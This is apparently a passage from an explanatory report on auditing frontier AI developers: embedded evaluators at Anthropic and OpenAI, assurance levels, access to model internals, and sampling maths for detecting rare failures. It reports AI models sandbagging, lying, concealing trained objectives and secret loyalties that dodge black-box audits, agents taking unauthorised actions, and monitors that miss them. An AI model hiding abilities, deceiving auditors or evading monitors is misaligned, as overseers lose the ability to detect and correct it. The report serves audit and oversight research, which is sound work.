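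Being close to the staff also gave METR some poor evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and individual productivity doesn't translate directly into the speed of a whole company. The assessors also changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times. If they had left after three weeks, they might have published a view they later abandoned.

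In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the more access reviewers have, the clearer the picture they can form. He is probably right about this question, since the relevant data existed nowhere else. The public learned less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

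### Working inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works at the developer, with access close to an employee's. The main advantage is that the evaluator does not need to know in advance which documents to request. They can follow a lead from a log entry to the person who wrote the code, and may hear about a problem before anyone has written a report on it.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an early trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, sent one researcher each. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the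 weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

Anthropic announced a larger arrangement on 15 October. The broadcaster CNA, citing the company's post, reported that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to the French technology site Clubic. An earlier Anthropic post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, assigns embedded evaluators to verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor measures such as how much research AI performs and how well people oversee it.

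METR's team is in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic grants, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and more freedom to publish, and those in the top tier also get access close to an employee's. Anthropic keeps newer partners in the lower tiers until it has seen that they can keep secrets and do the work.

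Even the top tier excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their internal design). Without customer data, the evaluators can't read the sessions in which a customer misuses a model, where evidence of that failure first appears. Legal privilege could keep parts of an internal inquiry from them if the company conducts it through its lawyers. The architecture matters because a model that does a great deal of computation between one visible word and the next could reason about deception without writing any of it down, a concern METR's 2025 checklist already included. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it, and that it worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for competitors.

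OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. The details below come from the assessors and from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers |
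| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers who use Goodfire's own analysis platform |

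These engagements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Each assessor may see more within its scope than METR saw in any of its document reviews. METR's assignment includes training transcripts, where rewarded cheating first becomes visible.

Critics object that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If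 any other employee approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The restriction on conversations probably limits what the evaluator can detect more than the restriction on documents does. The minutes may give an overruled safety decision one line, while the person who lost the argument remembers it in detail. If that person has to be on a list, or knows that the company will hear about the conversation, the evaluator may never learn which minutes to read. Thezvi also notes that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Failures of that kind appear first in staff and governance records.

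### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that can be used to compare arrangements like these. An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on information from the company and mostly supports conclusions about a particular system. An AAL-2 audit has greater access to non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

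The placements below are judgements based on those descriptions, since the organisations involved have not graded their own work in this way.

| Arrangement | Nearest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of public models | Below AAL-1 | No non-public information |
| METR's test of Opus 5.5 | AAL-1 | One model, ten business days |
| METR's reviews of risk reports | AAL-1, with elements of AAL-2 | Non-public evidence, but heavy reliance on the company's answers |
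| Frontier Risk Report | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Looks at whole companies, through information they supplied |
| METR's team at Anthropic | AAL-2 | Broad access to systems and staff, with a few exclusions |
| OpenAI's November assessors | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Deep access within narrow assignments |

A level describes what an arrangement permits, but the evaluators may not use all of it. METR's team at Anthropic had published nothing from its embedded work by early November. McCandlish described the acceleration study, which had begun well before the embedded programme, as separate from it.

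None of these arrangements is close to AAL-4. An evaluator at Anthropic who searches the internal systems and finds nothing could still have missed records kept elsewhere. Ruling that out would require a way to show that the visible records are complete, which permission to read them does not provide.

### Bank examiners and reactor inspectors

Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking early. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. Still, banks and nuclear plants have had outside inspectors on site for decades, and their history gives some idea of what on-site inspection can achieve.

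Good evidence on the effect of examiners is rare, because regulators send more examiners to the banks that worry them, and a simple comparison would make examiners look like a cause of trouble. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, avoided this problem by studying the effects of an office move. In 1983 the regulator of American savings and loan associations moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Many of the supervisory staff left instead of moving, and for a time the district's institutions received much less attention. Unusual risk at those institutions was not the reason for the move, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare them, before and after, with similar institutions in districts that had kept their examiners. The institutions whose supervision fell took on more risk.

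This is good evidence that examination changes behaviour, but less direct evidence for embedded evaluation. The examiners visited institutions and were not based there, so the study compares more supervision with less, not resident examiners with visiting ones. It also measures the risks that institutions took, not the share of problems that examiners found. An examiner can deter a bank from making reckless loans without detecting any. A developer's managers might likewise become more careful if METR's evaluators worked in the same office, but it is much less certain that an AI agent in training would.

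Inspectors based at a site can still miss serious damage, as they did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, with wide access to the site and its records. At Davis-Besse, coolant containing boric acid leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel for years. In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzle found a large cavity in the lid, where only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure coolant.

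The inspectors knew of several signs of the leak but did not recognise their significance. Boric acid had built up on the lid, and corrosion products were clogging filters elsewhere in the containment building. A 2004 review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, concluded that the regulator should have identified the corrosion. The regulator regarded the plant's owner as a good performer, and the owner had given it misleading information about inspections of the lid.

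Coverage at Davis-Besse was high, but the probability of finding what was wrong was low. The same was true of OpenAI's own responders and the agents' message board. An embedded evaluator who sits beside the responders, reads the same alerts and shares their assumptions could easily miss the same things. An outsider's advantage has to come from looking for different things, and it may fade after a year of regular contact with the people being audited.

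### Can a few people cover a whole laboratory?

Six people can't read everything a large AI developer produces. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, 9.2 million transcripts remained after a simple scan had filtered out the rest. Six evaluators each reading one transcript a minute would need nearly 13 working years to finish, and the company would have produced many more by then.

The developer's own staff can't keep up either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Many now build tools that make the agents' activity visible and watch those, which the study calls "meta-work".

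An embedded evaluator can do the same, which is the best reply to the objection. No auditor reads all of a company's records. In the trial at OpenAI, two researchers found real weaknesses in three weeks because they concentrated on one monitoring system. In 2025, a single question about training pressure led Anthropic to correct its report. Von Arx similarly says that employees tell an evaluator in interviews where the blind spots are.

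But evaluators can direct their attention only if they have something reliable to guide them. They can use search tools and monitors, but an evaluator who starts from a monitor's alerts will also miss whatever the monitor misses. Anthropic's first search missed an entire set of transcripts. Evaluators can also talk to staff, though OpenAI restricts these conversations to a list of approved employees. The company's incident file probably takes the least effort to use, since it is short because people have already decided that each entry deserved attention. OpenAI's file recorded the message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

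METR had asked to analyse internal incidents at OpenAI, citing Hugging Face as an example. The first assignment OpenAI agreed to covers a single training run, which OpenAI helped to choose, though METR may set its own priorities within it. The six evaluators at Anthropic can look across more of the company but will have to leave most of the material unread. If a developer offers only a few places to outsiders, a sensible first request would be the incident file and unrestricted conversations with the people who wrote it, followed by a sample of raw transcripts to check what the file leaves out.

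## Choosing how much of the model to examine

When an audit question concerns the model itself, the auditor must decide how much access to request. The model's answers may be enough, or the auditor may also need the probabilities it assigns to each word, the activations of its internal layers, its weights, or permission to train it further. Developers are generally more reluctant to grant each additional kind of access. In 2024 the best-known argument was that a rigorous audit needs nearly all of this access. Researchers have since measured how much some kinds help, and the results depend heavily on what the auditor is trying to find.

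### The 2024 case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had little more than that. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input and output tests. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

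A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Guessing tends to miss jailbreaks, odd failures that depend on subtle features of an input, and backdoors, in which a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave. An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that cause failures. The search often ends in text that looks like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

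A faulty model can also give acceptable answers. It may pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers it covers without fixing the reasoning. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' stated reasons tend not to match how they reached an answer. A black-box auditor also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. Safety training may suppress a dangerous ability without removing it. Researchers have undone such training by fine-tuning models on a few harmful examples, but an auditor can run this test only with permission to train the model.

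Casper and colleagues also point out that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of answers that showed none. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for this kind of analysis are still imperfect.

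Their paper surveys what an auditor can do with the weights, but it doesn't measure how many more failures an auditor would find with them in a fixed amount of time. One of its examples is somewhat encouraging for black-box auditors, because researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

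### Measuring access, queries and computing power together

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how far into the model the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and how much computing power goes into analysing the responses. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that returns a verdict based on what the auditor is allowed to see. The probe's number of adjustable parameters represents computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe gets only the model's answer. The next level adds the model's raw score or a summary of its word probabilities, and further levels add hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

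They did this for three audit tasks.

| Task | Question | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Substituted answers | Did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
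| Lie detection | Is the model's reply a lie? | Four open-weight language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

More queries and computing power improved estimates of fairness gaps more than deeper access did. Goyal and colleagues measured the average error of the estimated gap, which can range from 0 to 1. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor needs only the outputs, and the main difficulty is estimating the averages from a limited number of cases. For yes-or-no predictions, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 0.1 with 50 people from each group, but is at most 0.01 with 5,000 from each.

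The other two tasks have yes-or-no answers, and Goyal and colleagues score them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, it would raise about 55 false alarms for each lie it caught.

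In the task on substituted answers, the developer receives a query but reports the model's answer for a different input. A bank whose model had rejected an applicant from a protected group, for example, might report the answer for a similar applicant whom the model had accepted. The simulated developer chose the closest input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Probes given only the predictions stayed at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Averaged over the budgets, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first hidden layer by 0.05, to a final value of about 0.69. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100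 per model.

The simulated developer passed on the genuine internal values for the substituted input. A more determined developer could falsify those values too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder, because the false values would have to be consistent across many layers, but they didn't test it. An auditor would be safer with independent proof of which model processed which input.

The lie-detection experiments used existing transcripts of language models judging whether statements were true, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Probes trained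 on 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers reached 0.90, while those trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer reached 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, probes reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. On one kind, the probes for two of the models fell to chance. When probes had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts made them slightly worse on average at detecting unfamiliar kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor seldom knows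 beforehand what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to what an audit would achieve.

### Replacing one resource with another

Goyal and colleagues plot their results as level curves, each of which connects combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Adding more of a resource doesn't improve the audit where the curve runs parallel to that resource's axis.

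If a developer refuses to give access to its model's internals, an auditor measuring a fairness gap can ask for more queries instead and lose very little. More data is a much poorer substitute in lie detection, where access to one hidden layer helped more on average than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. For substituted answers, an auditor who saw only the predictions stayed at chance even with more queries or a larger probe, as Srivastava's bound would predict.

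An auditor can't draw these curves during a real audit, because that requires knowing the right answers and controlling every level of access. The auditor has to use curves from an experiment, which may not resemble the audit. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features. Even among the four language models, probes given only the reply text scored from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, and for Mistral more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A standard based on one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another. Goyal and colleagues also tested access only up to the activations. They did not test what an auditor gains from the training data or from permission to fine-tune, both of which have mattered in other experiments.

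### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model, and a team of auditors tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows what it hid, it can check the auditors' verdicts, which is rarely possible in a real audit.

Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams detected the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that could use only an API failed, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded. This agrees with the 2024 argument, but the evidence is a single failure by one team. The result also doesn't show whether the successful team needed the weights, the training data or both.

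Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor because human teams are expensive and can't repeat a game once they know the answer. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a lenient standard.

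| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and plain text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and messages that the model writes in the user's role, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, and replies whose opening words the agent supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
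| Chat, and changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent didn't use them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

White-box tools had mixed results. The five that Sheshadri and colleagues tested raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. A tool that lists the concepts active inside a model could help a lot in individual cases. The agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with this tool, compared with 1 of 16 with ordinary chat. However, it recognised the bias in 15 runs when it used the black-box tool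 that supplied the opening words of replies, along with that tool's helper.

Some tools distracted the agent. Models with altered activations often falsely reported faults, and the agent wasted time on these. Deeper access improved one factor of detection power, the evidence within reach, but sometimes lowered another, the probability of finding the failure in that evidence. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a related effect. White-box tools helped an auditor more than plain questioning did, though less than other techniques. When the auditor instead received internal information from a model without the secret, it did no better and sometimes did worse.

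The *AuditBench* results don't show that a chat window is enough for an audit, because continuing plain text or supplying the start of a reply requires more control over the input than a chat window offers. An auditor may gain more from a less restricted interface than from the weights, and the developer gives away less by providing it. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. Behaviours that researchers implant may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

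Sometimes a behaviour appears in so few situations that better questioning is of little use. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with a secret loyalty to one politician that affected their answers only under narrow conditions. Scripted black-box tests detected the loyalty only when the auditors knew whom the model favoured, and then only occasionally. Automated conversations without that knowledge couldn't reliably distinguish these models from ordinary ones. But another AI model that read samples of the training data could pick out the planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as they became rarer. This audit needed outside-the-box access to the complete training data, since a developer that wanted to hide such a loyalty could leave out the relevant examples.

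### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four auditors five models without saying how many were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging and three were honest, but some of the honest models had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could arouse suspicion.

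The auditors first had 160 person-hours in which they could use the weights and read the activations but couldn't train the models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models on up to 16 worked examples from each test. They recorded how strongly they believed that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Auditors' belief before training access | Auditors' belief with training access |
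|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Before the auditors could train the models, they classified only Oak correctly and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. A detector that read Cedar's activations indicated deception, but it also raised false alarms on other models, and the auditors didn't trust it.

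Training on a single correct example then greatly improved Cedar's scores, which exposed it. The auditors also became less suspicious of Maple. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five because they had changed their correct verdict on Oak, which underperformed only on hacking tasks. They ran out of time to train any model on those tasks, and Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would probably have exposed Oak. The game had only one team of auditors, so it can't provide detection rates for each kind of access, but it does show that access is of limited use without enough time to use it.

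Better scores after training don't prove that a model was sandbagging, since some of the honest models also improved. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need that proof. One correct example of the test task was enough to recover the full performance of both sandbagging models, so the auditor can train a model before measuring it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, but warn that full performance may be harder to recover in models that underperform for reasons of their own, perhaps because they recognise a test, than in models that researchers trained to underperform. The auditor also needs correct examples, and people may have to write them for the most capable models.

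### Do the outputs already contain the answer?

Before negotiating over access, the auditor should ask whether the model's outputs are enough to answer the audit's question. If they are, more queries and time will usually help more than access to the weights.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability in stroke patients from 25 facts about each patient, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. One kind of flaw made a model underestimate the risk for a group containing 6% to 13% of the patients. GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models but could only submit patient data and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and half of its audits took 16 minutes or less. A simple program that Liu and Yang had written for these kinds of flaw found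 all 24.

The flaws changed the predictions for many patients, so the outputs contained evidence of them. Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks. Its description of the networks then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their outputs, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Neither network had planted flaws, so the comparison shows how well the auditor could describe a model, not how well it could find faults.

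The auditor found the flaw but also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A human auditor would have had to sort through the reports, which takes more queries but no deeper access.

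In many audits the outputs contain the answer only for inputs that the auditor is unlikely to try, or only after further training.

| What the auditor wants to know | Where the answer lies | What to request first |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model treats two groups differently on average | Ordinary outputs | More queries |
| Whether a flaw affects a sizeable group of users | Ordinary outputs | More queries, and time to check each reported flaw |
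| Whether the model misbehaves in rare situations | Outputs that the auditor may never trigger | A less restricted interface and the training data |
| Whether the model has a hidden ability | Outputs after further training | Permission to fine-tune, and worked examples |
| Whether a reply is a lie | Partly the text, partly the hidden layers | One hidden layer, and several kinds of known lies for testing the detector |
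| Whether an answer belongs to the stated input | Not the answer itself | Internal layers, or proof of what the developer ran |

Auditors may misjudge which row applies. A trial with a known fault helps guard against this and takes little effort. The developer, or preferably a third party, plants a fault of the relevant kind in a copy of the model, and the auditors try to find it with the access they have been offered. If they can't, they have reason to ask for more access before the audit begins, and they can cite the specific failure when they negotiate.

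### Trade secrets, model theft and privacy

Developers resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal information. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model itself. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that hackers, including those working for governments, could attack an outside auditor's connection. These concerns are serious, but black-box access has risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary API access to infer properties of a model, extract its training data or train an imitation of it. Developers already accept these risks when they sell API access to customers.

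Casper and colleagues propose a secure interface that would let auditors run their own analysis on the developer's servers without letting them copy the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. But the results can leak information. For example, certain products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights. The developer would therefore want to review the auditor's requests, and someone else would have to settle disputes over the ones it refused. In 2024, Casper and colleagues considered how to make such an interface both flexible and secure an open research problem.

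Tlaie and Farrell list further technical protections, including secure enclaves and differential privacy. A secure enclave is isolated hardware that protects the data and programs inside it. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one record, but the noise can also obscure a small effect that the audit is trying to measure.

On-site work avoids sending anything to the auditor. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors examine nuclear facilities in person. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as preferable but not yet feasible. It has since become possible, as METR's team at Anthropic shows. But working on site doesn't guarantee access to the model. Goyal and colleagues note that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent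 six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

Confidentiality agreements can cover auditors as well as employees. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. They are less sure that, without legal support, a developer could enforce such an agreement as effectively against outsiders as against its own staff.

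Auditors can also ask for access to only part of the model. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, almost all the benefit for detecting familiar lies came from a single hidden layer, so an auditor looking for such lies has little reason to demand the whole model. The developer could run the auditor's probe on that layer and return only the scores. If the auditor wrote the test questions, the audit would not use any customer's conversations. The auditor would then have to trust the developer to run the probe on the right model and to report every score.

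## Calculating the chance of detection and dividing the budget

Even with good access, an auditor can usually read only a small part of what a developer records. The auditor has to decide how many records to read, how to pick them, and how to divide their time among different kinds of records.

Suppose a developer's AI agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month, and in 200 of those runs an agent does something unauthorised, such as connecting to an outside server. The developer logs every run and lets the auditor read any of the logs.

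### The chance of at least one detection

Let p be the failure rate, here 200 in 1,000,000 or 0.0002. Let s be the chance that the auditor recognises a failure when examining a run that contains one. A run picked at random leads to a detection with probability p × s, and fails to do so with probability 1 − ps. If the auditor picks n runs independently, the chance that none of them leads to a detection is (1 − ps)^n. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

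1 − (1 − ps)^n.

For a 95% chance, (1 − ps)^n must equal 0.05. When ps is small, n is about 3/(ps), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who recognises every failure (s = 1) has to read about 15,000 runs, and one who recognises 60% of them has to read about 25,000.

The formula assumes the auditor can pick the same run twice. Avoiding repeats lowers the required sample of 15,000 runs by only about 100. The length of the list also hardly matters. If the developer logged 100 million runs with the same failure rate, a random sample of 15,000 would still give about a 95% chance of detection.

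Auditors need far smaller samples to find common failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors ask an AI developer's staff to explain work that AI may largely have written, to check that somebody understands it. If a quarter of these audits would end in failure, 17 chosen at random give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60% of failures in the first case, they would need 29 audits instead of 17.

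At five minutes a run, reading 25,000 runs takes more than 2,000 hours, or over a year's work for one person. Because the chance of detection depends on the product of p, s and n, better recognition can replace a larger sample. Raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 would cut the sample to about 16,600 runs and save nearly 700 hours, so a better search tool or a few weeks of training could easily save more time than it takes.

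### Recognition and false alarms

Auditors rarely know s, and it can be very low. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that read transcripts of agents taking tests and looked for four kinds of flaw in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. Judged against human grading, the scanners and combinations of scanners caught between 10% and 93% of the flawed transcripts. The sample in the example would be about 16,000 runs if s were 93% and about 150,000 if it were 10%.

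Measuring s requires many known failures. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed cases give a usable estimate, accurate to within about 8.5 percentage points if the true figure is 85%. Collecting that many would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts at a failure rate of 10%, or half a million at the example's rate of 0.02%. The team struggled to collect 100 even after favouring transcripts that the scanners had flagged. One scanner's estimated recognition rate of 74% had a confidence interval from 42% to 100%. It is more practical to plant failures in copies of real transcripts and count how many the auditors catch, though the result may overstate s for natural failures.

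The formula also assumes that the auditor's misses are independent, so that each further failure gives another chance of detection. This is wrong if the auditor has a blind spot. Suppose all 200 unauthorised actions are of one kind, and there is a 60% chance that the auditor knows how to recognise that kind. The chance of detection then cannot exceed 60%, however many runs the auditor reads. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a behaviour that one automatic detector's rule could not represent, and which made up 10% to 85% of the fault events that the traces could settle. Traces can also be inconclusive, as they were for 12 of 17 fault events in a pilot test of one model. An auditor who counts such traces towards n will overstate the chance of detection.

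False alarms are a separate problem. If the auditor wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent runs, a sample of 25,000 runs will produce about 25 false alarms. The auditor also recognises three of the roughly five real failures in the sample, so only about one alert in nine is genuine.

Current scanners may do much worse. Those that Mohl and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 2% to 20% of transcripts, which would mean 500 to 5,000 false alarms in a sample of 25,000. The scanners were looking for flaws in tests, and many of the disputed cases were ambiguous, so the rates for unauthorised actions could be quite different. But somebody has to check every alert, and when failures are this rare, checking can take more of the auditor's time than anything else.

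Combining two scanners changes the balance between detection and false alarms. For answers left within the agent's reach, flagging a transcript when either scanner flagged it caught 75% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Averaging the two grades and rounding down, which favours agreement, caught only 39% but lowered the false-alarm rate to 4%. At these rates, the first method would reach a 95% chance of detection in the example after about 20,000 runs and produce 4,000 false alarms. The second would need about 38,000 runs but produce only 1,500 false alarms. If computers do the first reading and people check the alerts, the second method is cheaper.

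If a scanner costs little to run, the auditor can apply it to all 1,000,000 runs, much as Anthropic did in its search for break-ins. At s = 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would find about 120 of the 200 failures and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Scanning every run removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but if the scanner can't detect a certain type of failure, the search will miss every instance of it.

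### When failures come in clusters

Developers often store runs in batches, for example one for each test or training job. Reading a few whole batches is convenient, but it can invalidate the calculation. Suppose the million runs form 1,000 equal batches and all 200 failures are in one of them, because somebody misconfigured that batch's network connection. An auditor who reads 15 batches chosen at random reads 15,000 runs, but has only a 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%, chance of including the bad batch.

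If the auditor instead picks 15,000 individual runs at random from the full list, the chance of detection is still 95%, because this ignores the batches. Taking 15 runs from each batch raises the chance slightly, to about 96.5%. A fifth of the runs in the bad batch contain a failure, so the chance that none of the 15 contains one is about 0.8^15, or 3.5%. The auditor has to open all 1,000 batches, which may take more negotiation and more time to understand each task.

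Real failures cluster. Anthropic's first review found its three break-ins in six runs that shared a mistake in the test set-up. At OpenAI, many agents used the same server and learned from one another's messages. In either case, an auditor who received a few complete and honest batches could easily have received only batches without the failures.

Bodkin and colleagues assume in their calculation that failures of understanding are independent from one piece of work to the next, but failures can also cluster within teams. If one overworked team accounts for most of them, 17 audits of other teams will find little. Bodkin and colleagues suggest making some of the random selections separately within each organisational unit, which would reduce this risk.

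### Random and targeted samples

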